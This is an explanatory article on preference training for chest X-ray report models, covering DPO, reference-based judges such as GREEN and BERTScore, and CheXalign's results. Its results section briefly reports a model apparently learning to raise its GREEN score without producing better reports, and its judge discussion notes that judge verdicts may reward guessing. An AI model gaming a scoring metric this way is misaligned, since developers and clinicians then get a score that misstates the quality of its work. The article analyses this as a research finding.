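# Judging with or without expert references when building preference pairs for image-and-text models

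## What are preference pairs, and why is it hard to judge answers about images?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. It can caption a photograph, or draft the chest X-ray report that a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, would otherwise write. Developers train these models in stages, and a later stage often uses preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, where a judge has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on many pairs shifts the model towards the kind of answer the judge chose. The judge may be a person, a language model, another vision-language model, or a formula that scores text.

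Chest X-ray reports show why answers about images can be hard to judge. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prints one X-ray with two machine-written drafts of its report. The first draft describes an opacity (a pale patch) at the base of the left lung and calls the lungs clear elsewhere. The second mentions the same patch, but adds that the heart is enlarged and that there are small pleural effusions (pools of fluid between lung and chest wall) on both sides. Both drafts are fluent and sound like a radiologist, so a layperson cannot tell from the words which is better. They probably couldn't tell from the X-ray either, since interpreting chest X-rays takes specialized training, as noted in *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a public collection of X-rays.

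There is a third document, though. A radiologist had already reported on this X-ray, and that report mentions small effusions on both sides and a mildly enlarged heart. With it in hand, anyone who can compare two paragraphs will pick the second draft. A radiologist who checked the drafts for Hein and colleagues, with both the X-ray and the earlier report to go by, found the same two faults in the first one: it missed the effusions, and it was wrong about the rest of the lungs. (Both drafts also call something "stable", which is a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the model never received. The radiologist marked those remarks separately, as neither right nor wrong.)

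A judge who is not a radiologist has two sources of evidence, the image and the expert's text. The expert's text is the reference, an answer written beforehand that the judge can compare new answers with.

### From imitation to comparison

Before any preference pairs come in, the model learns by supervised fine-tuning, which means training it to reproduce given answers, here the radiologists' reports. The quantity to minimise is

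$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt (the X-ray and an instruction to report on it), $y$ is the radiologist's report, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, would write exactly that report. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the training examples. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the logarithm breaks up into a sum with one term per token. Each term has the same standing. The "no" in "no pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung) counts as one token among dozens, even though dropping it reverses the diagnosis.

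Supervised fine-tuning also never shows the model that an answer is bad. Hein and colleagues cite an experiment by Hong and colleagues in which training on good answers raised the probability of the bad ones as well. Preference pairs give the model a signal against the bad answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to get people to compare two answers than to get an expert to write a good one.

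The older way of using the pairs had two steps. Developers first fitted a reward model, a separate network that predicts a score for each answer, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate network. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, trains on the pairs with a single loss:

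$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model, a frozen copy from before DPO began, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since the start. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the model may move from the starting model.

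The formula looks arbitrary, but it follows from two assumptions. One is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences: every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. The other is the goal of the older method, high scores with a penalty for drift. The best model under that goal has a known form, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the score gives

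$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + (\text{a term that depends only on } x)$$

The last term takes a great deal of computation, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss, which uses the language model's own probabilities in place of a reward model.

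On the first step the two copies are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss on every pair is about 0.69. Suppose the log-ratio of the chosen report later rises to 5 and that of the rejected report falls to −15, a gap of 20. With $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket comes to 2 and the loss drops to about 0.13, so there is little left to gain from this pair. With $\beta = 0.05$ the same gap gives a loss of about 0.31, and training will keep widening it. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from its starting point.

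The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model's parameters, raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A pair has more weight in the gradient when the model currently ranks it wrongly than when it ranks it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while both become less probable, provided the rejected one's log-probability falls faster.

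DPO is now a routine tool. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps up to date, lists Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the open models whose developers used it. The DPO loss has no term for the reason behind a verdict or for the judge's confidence. In the example above, a verdict for the second draft would raise the probability of the whole text, including its unverifiable remarks about stability. If the judge had picked the wrong draft, the same loss would have trained the model to leave out effusions.

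### From human labels to AI judges

At first, people did most of the judging. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method in which a language model replaced crowdworkers in judging which of two answers was less harmful, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this substitution by training some models on AI labels and others on human labels, then asking people to rank the results. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to a supervised baseline 71% of the time and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When raters compared the two models directly, they preferred each equally often. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human labels.

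The price gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI label less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares what a fixed budget buys. It estimates that a human-labelled pair costs about 1.30 dollars, while a synthetic pair, in which language models write the answers as well as label them, costs one to two cents. At equal cost, synthetic pairs matched or beat every human source on helpfulness until the budget reached 13,000 dollars, when human labels did better for two of the three models tested. Another language model scored these results, which might favour the synthetic pairs, but on helpfulness it agreed with two human annotators in 72% and 76% of cases, not far below the 80% agreement between the annotators themselves.

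People are still needed. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and AI labels are the reverse. This matters for training because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of pairs, whereas a model will learn a consistent error as if it were a preference.

These comparisons also had an advantage that image tasks lack, because a judge of two summaries can read the post they summarise. The evidence for an X-ray report is in the image, so a language model that receives only the two drafts can assess little beyond style and plausibility. It could accept a well-written report that describes a different patient's chest. A vision-language judge receives the image too, but it must read it reliably, a skill the model in training has not yet mastered. Hein and colleagues consider a high-quality vision-language judge difficult to obtain, and propose a text-only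 judge with a reference instead.

### What the judge has to go on

The practice of giving a judge a reference predates its use with images. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three ways to use a language model as a judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and scores it. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the judge's prompt. These methods can be combined, and all of them can yield preference pairs. A pairwise verdict is already a preference pair, and when answers are scored separately, the higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one.

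The number of possible pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Single scores may miss small differences, and they may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the order of two similar answers, GPT-4, the most consistent judge they tested, gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. To reduce this effect, Banerjee and colleagues took 32 votes per pair, with the answers in random order, and used the majority verdict. This makes the label stable but doesn't ensure that it is correct.

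How much a reference helps depends on the kind of question. On open-ended chat questions, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time without a reference, about as often as people agreed with one another. But in 20 trials on ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. Prompting it to reason step by step first reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference reduced them to 3. GPT-4 could solve a problem when asked it separately and still misjudge answers to it, because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023 and would rarely get such questions wrong today. But an X-ray report is more like the maths questions than the chat, because most of its sentences are either true or false. A judge that can't establish the truth on its own may still be able to check an answer against a reference.

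Judges of answers about images differ in whether they see the image and whether they see a reference, and any combination is possible. The table gives one example of each combination. GREEN is a language-model judge of radiology reports, and *RadRef* (2026) introduces a metric for the same task.

| | Sees no reference | Sees a reference |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not see the image** | The pairwise text judge of Zheng and colleagues | GREEN |
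| **Sees the image** | *RadRef* | The radiologist who checked drafts for Hein and colleagues |

Below, a reference-based judge scores an answer by comparing it with a reference, and it is text-only unless otherwise noted. A reference-free judge scores an answer using only the prompt and the image.

### Why chest X-rays are the test case

Most of the evidence on these judges comes from chest X-ray reporting, partly because radiologists are so hard to get hold of. Hein and colleagues point to staff shortages and rising workloads, and call the cost of collecting radiologists' preferences at scale prohibitive. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) enrolled four radiologists to assess 332 X-rays, but kept only the two who contributed more than five annotations. *CRIMSON* (2026) introduces RadPref, a set of 100 cases, each with two candidate reports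 rated by radiologists. That is enough to test a judge but far too little to train a model. Hein and colleagues, by comparison, had about 148,000 training examples to build pairs from. Even at one minute per pair, a radiologist would need nearly 2,500 hours to label them all, which is more than a year of full-time work.

Mistakes can also be dangerous. The lowest grade on the five-point RadPref scale is for reports that are "completely wrong or clinically dangerous", and a report can get that grade even if it reads well. A judge that rewards polish over accuracy would do more harm here than in a chatbot.

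The reference-based route is possible because hospitals already hold expert answers in bulk. The best-known public collection is MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson and colleagues assembled from 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients at the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It contains 377,110 images from 2011 to 2016, according to *Ran Score* (2026). *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* notes that radiologists wrote the accompanying reports during routine care, so model developers don't need new expert time to get the references. Although the collection is public, researchers need credentialed access and must accept a data-use agreement, according to *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026).

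The second large English collection, *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), adds the radiologists' reports to an existing set of X-rays, giving 223,228 image–report pairs from 187,711 studies of 64,725 patients. These come from inpatient and outpatient centres rather than an emergency department, so the collection is useful for checking whether a model trained on MIMIC-CXR still works elsewhere. Nearly all the reports have an "impression", the radiologist's summary and interpretation, but only 47,328 have a "findings" section with the detailed observations. Each report covers all the images in its study and may draw on the patient's earlier X-rays, so a report used as a reference can include statements that nobody could confirm from a single image.

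## How can a judge that never sees the image rank answers about it?

The judge can compare each answer with the radiologist's report on the same X-ray. Hein and colleagues used this idea to build CheXalign, a pipeline for making preference pairs. It needs a collection of X-rays with reports, a model that can draft reports, and a judge that can compare two texts.

### From one X-ray to one preference pair

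Hein and colleagues ran the pipeline on two open models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning: CheXagent, with 8 billion parameters, and its successor CheXagent-2, with 3 billion. They took a random 80,000 examples from the training part of MIMIC-CXR for the first model and all 148,000 for the second. Each example goes through four steps:

1. The model writes four reports on the same X-ray at temperature 1.0. Temperature sets how random the writing is. At 1.0 the model draws each token according to its own probabilities. At 0 it would always take the likeliest token and write the same report four times.
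2. The judge scores each draft against the findings section of the radiologist's report.
3. The draft with the highest score becomes the chosen answer and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. The other two go to waste.
4. If all four drafts have the same score, the example drops out.

The drafts come from the model that will later train on them, so the pairs concern mistakes that this model makes. The procedure also takes little compute. GREEN, the slower of the two judges that Hein and colleagues tried, needs about one second per draft on a single data-centre GPU when run in batches. Judging four drafts for each of 80,000 X-rays would therefore take one GPU about four days.

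With CheXagent, the last step removed 1,246 examples (1.6%) when GREEN was the judge and 31 (0.04%) with BERTScore, a general-purpose measure of how similar two texts are. With CheXagent-2, the shares were 2.5% and 0.1%. The step probably removed more examples with GREEN because GREEN divides one small whole number by another, so quite different drafts can get the same score, while BERTScore averages dozens of decimals and almost never produces ties.

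However, only exact ties drop out, and DPO ignores the size of the score gap, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 0.5. Pairing the best and worst of four drafts makes small gaps less common than pairing two random drafts would. For CheXagent, GREEN scores averaged 0.63 for chosen reports and 0.26 for rejected ones.

One pair that Hein and colleagues print shows that a chosen draft can still contain an error. The patient has a breathing tube, a feeding tube and extensive opacities in both lungs, worse on the left. The rejected draft describes the opacities but leaves out the feeding tube and adds rib fractures that the radiologist's report doesn't mention. The chosen draft gets the opacities right and mentions both tubes, but it puts the end of the feeding tube in the esophagus, while the radiologist's report puts it in the stomach. The chosen draft scored 0.38 on GREEN and the rejected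 one 0.17. BERTScore produced the same pair, with scores of 0.90 and 0.85. The chosen draft is only the best of four, so training will reinforce its misplaced tube along with the rest of the draft.

Hein and colleagues also checked the pairs with CheXbert F1, a measure that neither judge uses. It extracts 14 labels, such as "edema" or "fracture", from each of two reports and calculates how well they agree. With GREEN as the judge, CheXagent's chosen drafts scored 0.67 and its rejected drafts 0.51, pooled over all labels. With BERTScore as the judge, they scored 0.68 and 0.49. Both judges evidently sort drafts by medical content, at least as far as the 14 labels capture it. But CheXbert F1 compares the drafts with the same radiologist's report, so it can't show whether that report was right.

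### How GREEN counts findings and errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, set out to build a judge whose score a person could trace back to particular mistakes. The judge is a language model that reads the reference and one draft, with no image. It lists the findings on which the two agree, and then the draft's errors, which fall into six types:

- a finding that the reference does not contain
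- a finding of the reference that the draft leaves out
- a finding in the wrong place
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the reference does not make
- a comparison in the reference that the draft leaves out

The judge also sorts errors into clinically significant ones, which could change how doctors treat the patient, and insignificant ones. Only the significant errors enter the score:

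$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{m}{m + e}$$

Here $m$ is the number of matched findings and $e$ is the total number of significant errors across the six types. If no findings match, the score is 0.

Suppose a reference contains four findings: an enlarged heart, small effusions, an opacity in the left lung and a broken rib. Draft A reports the first three, misses the rib and invents a nodule. If all errors are significant, it scores 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. Draft B reports only the opacity, so it has one match and three omissions and scores 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Draft A wins despite its invented nodule because inventions and omissions count equally. Significant errors also count equally regardless of severity, so missing a collapsed lung lowers the score as much as missing a small effusion. A draft with no matches scores 0 whether it contains one error or ten.

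In one example from the judge's training data, the reference describes "faint infiltrates in the upper middle right field", and the draft changes this to "subpleural infiltrates in the upper dorsal right field". The analysis lists three matched findings and one significant error of location, which gives a score of 3/4 = 0.75. Two of the matches are "Costophrenic sinuses are clear" and "No other notable findings", so normal observations count as much as signs of disease. The analysis also omits the change from "faint" to "subpleural".

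GPT-4 wrote that analysis. To make a judge that hospitals could run on their own computers, Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 analyse 100,000 pairs of reports in this way and trained smaller open models to reproduce its analyses. They built 20,000 pairs by each of five methods so that the pairs would cover many kinds of disagreement. Some pairs were two unrelated reports or two very similar ones. In others, the second text was a report with sentences removed and shuffled, a report with individual findings altered, or a draft by a report-writing model. The judge they chose, which CheXalign also uses, has 7 billion parameters.

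Ostmeier and colleagues compared this counting method with directly asking a model which of two drafts is better. Two radiologists looked at 100 X-rays with two machine-written reports each and picked the better report, and the comparison left out the cases on which they disagreed. GREEN ranked the reports as the radiologists did in 62% of the remaining cases. GPT-4, given the reference and asked directly for a verdict, agreed with the radiologists in 23%. When GPT-4 did the counting and the formula did the ranking, agreement rose to 68%, so the improvement came from the counting scheme and not from the specially trained model. The 23% makes the direct request look worse than it was, because GPT-4 could also answer that the reports were equal, which could never match the radiologists' choice in these cases. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for GREEN's 62% runs from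 49% to 75%, which just includes the 50% expected by chance.

### How BERTScore matches words

BERTScore contains no medical knowledge beyond what a general language model has learned about words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed it for translations and image captions. Older scores count the words and phrases that two texts share, so they penalise paraphrase. With the reference "people like foreign cars", they rate "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

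BERTScore compares meanings word by word. A small language model turns every token of both texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its sentence. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Each token then looks for its closest counterpart in the other text:

$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i \in r}\max_{j \in y} \cos(i,j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j \in y}\max_{i \in r} \cos(i,j) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

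Here $r$ is the reference, $y$ is the draft, and $|r|$ and $|y|$ are their lengths in tokens. Recall $R$ measures how well the draft covers the reference, and precision $P$ measures how much of the draft has a counterpart in the reference. The final score $F$ is high only if both $R$ and $P$ are high.

For example, the reference might be "small effusion" and the draft "tiny effusion seen". If the similarity (these values are invented) is 0.9 between "small" and "tiny", 1.0 between the two occurrences of "effusion", and 0.6 between "seen" and its closest match in the reference, then recall is (0.9 + 1.0)/2 = 0.95. Precision is (0.9 + 1.0 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.83, and the score is about 0.89.

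In practice the scores fall within a narrow range, perhaps because of how such models arrange their embeddings. CheXagent's chosen reports averaged 0.90 and its rejected ones 0.85. Zhang and colleagues suggest stretching the scale to make it easier to read, but this doesn't affect the preference pairs, which depend only on the ranking.

The more serious worry is that BERTScore does not identify findings. A missing "no" before "pneumothorax" lowers a draft's score by little more than one token's match, while GREEN should count it as a significant error. Surprisingly, training on pairs ranked by BERTScore improved the reports of Hein and colleagues' first model about as much as training on pairs ranked by GREEN, and more on some measures.

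### Checking in both directions

Both judges compare the texts in both directions, from the draft to the reference and from the reference to the draft. BERTScore does this by computing precision and recall, and GREEN does it by counting invented content as well as omissions.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested language-model judges that check an answer against a reference in only one direction. The judge labelled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference, and an answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. One version split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference, while another split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each one. On a set of questions with several correct answers, where half of the test answers were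 incomplete, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time when it started from the answer and 97.5% when it started from the reference. The difference was larger with GPT-4.1, which recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete when it started from the answer, but 87% when it started from the reference.

A judge that checks only the claims in a draft has no list of what the draft should include. It would give full marks to an X-ray report that mentions a single true finding, and a model trained on its verdicts could learn to write very little. Checking the answer's claims did work well on another set, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference. The results on incomplete answers depend on a strict standard of completeness, because those answers were references cut in half by a fixed rule. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand with a looser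 standard, the version that started from the answer's claims beat a general rubric that had previously beaten it. For X-ray reports, the strict standard seems closer to what a doctor needs, at least for findings that would change treatment.

### Why the judge can do without the image

The argument for a text-only judge is that a radiologist has already done the hard part, reading the X-ray, and written down the result. The judge only has to decide whether two pieces of text describe the same chest, and language models are far better at comparing texts than at reading X-rays. Hein and colleagues call the resulting verdicts factually grounded because they are based on what an expert saw in the image.

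The argument is only as reliable as the reference. The judge's score is a function $s(y, r)$ of the draft $y$ and the reference $r$. The image $x$ affects the score only through the radiologist, who looked at it and wrote $r$. If a different X-ray had the same report, the judge would give the same verdicts on the same drafts. It would also go on ranking as usual if a filing error had attached the report to the wrong patient.

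A draft therefore gets no credit for a true finding that the reference lacks. GREEN counts it as a false finding, and the draft loses points if the finding is significant. This happens in practice because radiologists do leave visible things out of their reports.

A draft can also earn credit for something that nobody could see in the image. Two of GREEN's six error types concern comparisons with an earlier X-ray, which the model may never have received. If the reference calls the heart "unchanged" and the draft does not, GREEN can count an omission. A draft that guesses "unchanged" avoids the penalty. The judge cannot distinguish a guess from an observation, so training on its verdicts may encourage guessing.

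A reference can be a poor substitute for the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges that look for unsupported statements in summaries of articles. A judge with neither the article nor a reference scored 0.565. With a good reference summary in place of the article, the judge scored 0.552, and repeat runs gave nearly the same figure. The reference didn't help because the judge flagged true statements as unsupported when the reference left them out. Even when given both the article and the reference, the judge seemed to rely mainly on the reference.

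This should be less of a problem for X-ray reports. A summary leaves out most of its article on purpose, whereas the findings section is supposed to cover whatever matters in the image. Preference pairs also need only a ranking. If all four drafts mention the same true finding that the radiologist left out, the judge penalizes them all similarly and their order may well stay the same. The ranking goes wrong when only one draft mentions the finding, because only that draft is penalized.

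### Does the judge defer to the reference?

All of this depends on the judge treating the reference as true. BERTScore always does because it is a formula, but a language model may instead rely on what it learned in training.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by giving judges deliberately wrong references. They took questions from four collections and replaced each correct reference answer with a false one, either a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, or a plausible mistake. Then they wrote two candidate answers per question, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the false one. They told the judge to grade by the reference, so it should have accepted whichever candidate matched the reference it was given. Since half the candidates match that reference, a judge that guessed at random would be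 right 50% of the time.

The table shows results for five of the 13 judges on SciQ, a collection of school-level science questions. The results in the correct-reference column come from the questions used for the random swaps.

| Judge | Correct reference | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
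| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

Most of GPT-4o's errors with random references came from rejecting answers that agreed with the reference. It accepted only 14% of such answers. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate answer were "Bing Russell", an actor's name. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the right answer was Shere Khan, and it marked the candidate wrong.

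The judges understood the task, since a judge's accuracy hardly fell when Lee and colleagues chose false references that agreed with its own mistaken beliefs. The judges overruled references most on facts that never change and least on fast-changing facts, about which they presumably had weaker beliefs. Size alone did not help, as some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

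Better prompts only partly helped GPT-4o. On the science questions, random false references lowered its accuracy by 48.7 percentage points under the standard prompt. An explicit instruction to judge solely by the reference cut the loss to 34.1 points. Adding worked examples made no real difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the loss to 66.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning had helped GPT-4 grade maths answers in earlier tests by Zheng and colleagues, but there the judge was supposed to rely on its own knowledge. Here, the reasoning let the judge recall the true answer and side with it. With plausible false references, which conflicted less with the judge's knowledge, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss slightly, from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

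The prompt's wording also matters in ordinary use, when the reference is correct. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that judges gain little from a reference unless the prompt explains how to use it. One of the paper's prompts tells the judge to act mainly as a matcher and pick the output more similar to the reference. GREEN's prompt is similar in that it defines most errors as differences between the draft and the reference.

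GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the tests by Lee and colleagues, which suggests that newer judges mostly avoid the problem, at least when they grade short factual answers. But in *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer questions from a given passage and ignore their own beliefs, and GPT-5.2 still did about 31 points worse when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. This was the largest gap among the models tested. Answering from a passage is a different task from grading, but Sun and colleagues saw the same bias in a language model that graded free-text answers, so they switched to multiple-choice questions.

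The swapped-reference tests covered only question answering, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over to X-ray reports. There is good reason to expect less trouble, because a judge needs its own answer to overrule a reference, and a text-only judge has no independent information about whether this patient's left lung contains an opacity. In this respect, X-ray findings resemble the fast-changing facts on which judges most readily deferred to the reference.

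GREEN still depends on the judge's own beliefs about medicine, because only clinically significant errors lower the score and the reference usually doesn't settle which errors are significant. The reference can show that the draft missed an effusion, for example, but the judge must usually decide whether that omission is significant. Radiologists don't fully agree on this either. When six of them counted the significant errors in 200 pairs of reports, their counts differed from one another by an average of 0.83 errors per pair, and GREEN's counts differed from theirs by an average of 1.02.

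## What does training on reference-judged pairs add to imitating the references?

The models in CheXalign had already been trained to reproduce radiologists' reports before preference training. Preference training uses the same reports again, this time as a standard for judging the model's own drafts. This second step is worthwhile only if it teaches something that imitation doesn't.

### Why imitation makes bad answers more likely too

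In the *ORPO* experiment mentioned earlier, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small language model on only the chosen answers from a public set of preference pairs. The rejected answers became more probable too, and some ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

The supervised fine-tuning loss explains why both rise. At each position, the loss depends only on the probability of the expert's token. Raising that probability lowers the total for all other tokens, without specifically targeting the harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert's ten-token sentence puts an effusion on the left, and the model at first gives every token in it a probability of 0.5, with "right" as the only alternative to "left". Training raises the nine other tokens to 0.8 and "left" to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for "right". The correct sentence's probability rises from about 0.001 to 0.094. The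 probability of the sentence with the wrong side also rises, from about 0.001 to 0.040, making it about 40 times as likely as before. Imitation taught the model something about the side, but mostly it taught the wording that both sentences share.

Real reports are similarly lopsided. According to *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), most of their tokens are template-like and carry no diagnostic information, so training can easily overlook the few that do. *Astra* (2026), which covers reports on three-dimensional CT scans, similarly found that supervised fine-tuning captured the language of reports and that reinforcement learning then improved diagnostic accuracy.

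### What the rejected answer contributes

The two effusion sentences are identical up to "left" or "right", so the log-ratios of the shared words cancel, and DPO's training step raises the probability of "left" and lowers that of "right". Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call the push against the rejected answer a negative gradient. In toy problems and in experiments with chat models, they found that methods with a negative gradient generally beat methods that only imitate good answers, as did methods that keep drawing fresh answers from the model during training. Imitation spreads probability over all the good answers at once and is slow to take it away from the bad ones.

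Training on pairs has the largest advantage over imitation when the starting model rarely writes the best answers. Tajwar and colleagues found that simply imitating good answers can be enough when the model already writes the best ones often.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula for the model that DPO would arrive at with unlimited data and training, if chosen and rejected answers were independent draws:

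$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are how often an answer appears among the chosen and the rejected answers. As a rough illustration for CheXalign, suppose an X-ray shows an effusion that the starting model mentions in 30% of its drafts, and the judge always prefers a draft that mentions it. The best of four drafts mentions the effusion unless all four miss it, so the chosen draft mentions it $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, of the time. A model that perfectly imitated the chosen drafts would therefore also mention it 76% of the time. The worst of four mentions it only if all four do, which happens 0.8% of the time. With these two figures and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 99.4%, and smaller values of $\beta$ bring the result closer to 100%.

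The example also shows that most of the improvement came from the chosen drafts. Pan and colleagues think this is typical. They trained a chat model on pairs, controlling the quality of both the chosen and rejected answers, and scored it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general conversation, with a correction for answer length. The starting model scored 12.7. When the chosen answer was the best available, the score was between 33.6 and 36.5, whatever the quality of the rejected answer. When the rejected answer was the worst available, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen answer improved.

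These results don't directly contradict those of Tajwar and colleagues, since a rejected answer can be necessary even if its exact quality matters little. But they raise the possibility that CheXalign might have captured much of the benefit by training only on the best of the four drafts, with no rejected reports.

### What the training changed in CheXalign

Hein and colleagues trained each model for one pass through its pairs. They froze the image encoder and updated only the language model, so any improvement had to come from better use of what the encoder already extracted. Besides DPO, they tried four related methods on CheXagent. One of these, KTO, doesn't need pairs because it trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so each pair supplies two examples.

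The main test was CheXbert F1. The table gives the average of four versions of it on a scale of 0 to 100. Two versions use all 14 labels and two use a subset of five. For each set of labels, one version pools all decisions, so common findings affect the score most, and the other averages over labels, so rare findings count as much as common ones.

| Model | Judge for the training data | Average CheXbert F1 | GREEN |
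|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, before | – | 47.9 | 0.249 |
| CheXagent + DPO | GREEN | 51.4 | 0.325 |
| CheXagent + KTO | GREEN | 51.7 | 0.328 |
| CheXagent + DPO | BERTScore | 53.7 | 0.285 |
| CheXagent + KTO | BERTScore | 54.6 | 0.304 |
| CheXagent-2, before | – | 55.1 | 0.326 |
| CheXagent-2 + DPO | GREEN | 56.4 | 0.387 |
| CheXagent-2 + DPO | BERTScore | 55.0 | 0.352 |

Training on reference-judged pairs clearly improved CheXagent. As expected, training on each judge's pairs gave the best score on that judge's own measure, but pairs judged by the general-purpose BERTScore led to a higher CheXbert F1 than pairs judged by the specialised GREEN. Hein and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to raise its GREEN score in ways that don't make reports better.

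The results for CheXagent-2 are much weaker. Only one of its CheXbert measures changed significantly, and only at the lenient 10% level. That measure, the pooled score over 14 labels, rose from 57.8 to 59.7 with either judge. With BERTScore as judge, agreement improved on common findings but worsened on rarer ones. It rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on an enlarged heart and from 0.82 to 0.85 on tubes and other devices, but fell from 0.28 to 0.07 on pneumonia and from 0.24 to 0.13 on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). With GREEN as judge, agreement on pneumonia rose from 0.28 to 0.33, but agreement on fractures fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

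Sampling settings may explain part of the difference between the two models. In the final test, CheXagent wrote at temperature 1.0, whereas CheXagent-2 always took the most likely token. Preference training concentrates probability on fewer answers, which makes random sampling less risky. Some of CheXagent's gain could therefore be a gain in consistency that a lower temperature would have provided without further training. CheXagent-2 also scored 55.1 before any preference training, slightly more than the best version of CheXagent after it. Together, a newer design and the clinical reason for the X-ray as an extra input raised the score at least as much as the preference pairs did.

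GREEN scores also rose on reports from the other hospital system, in CheXpert Plus, which the preference training did not use. CheXagent's score rose from 0.248 to as much as 0.341, and CheXagent-2's from 0.349 to 0.387. These test sets had only 208 and 151 cases.

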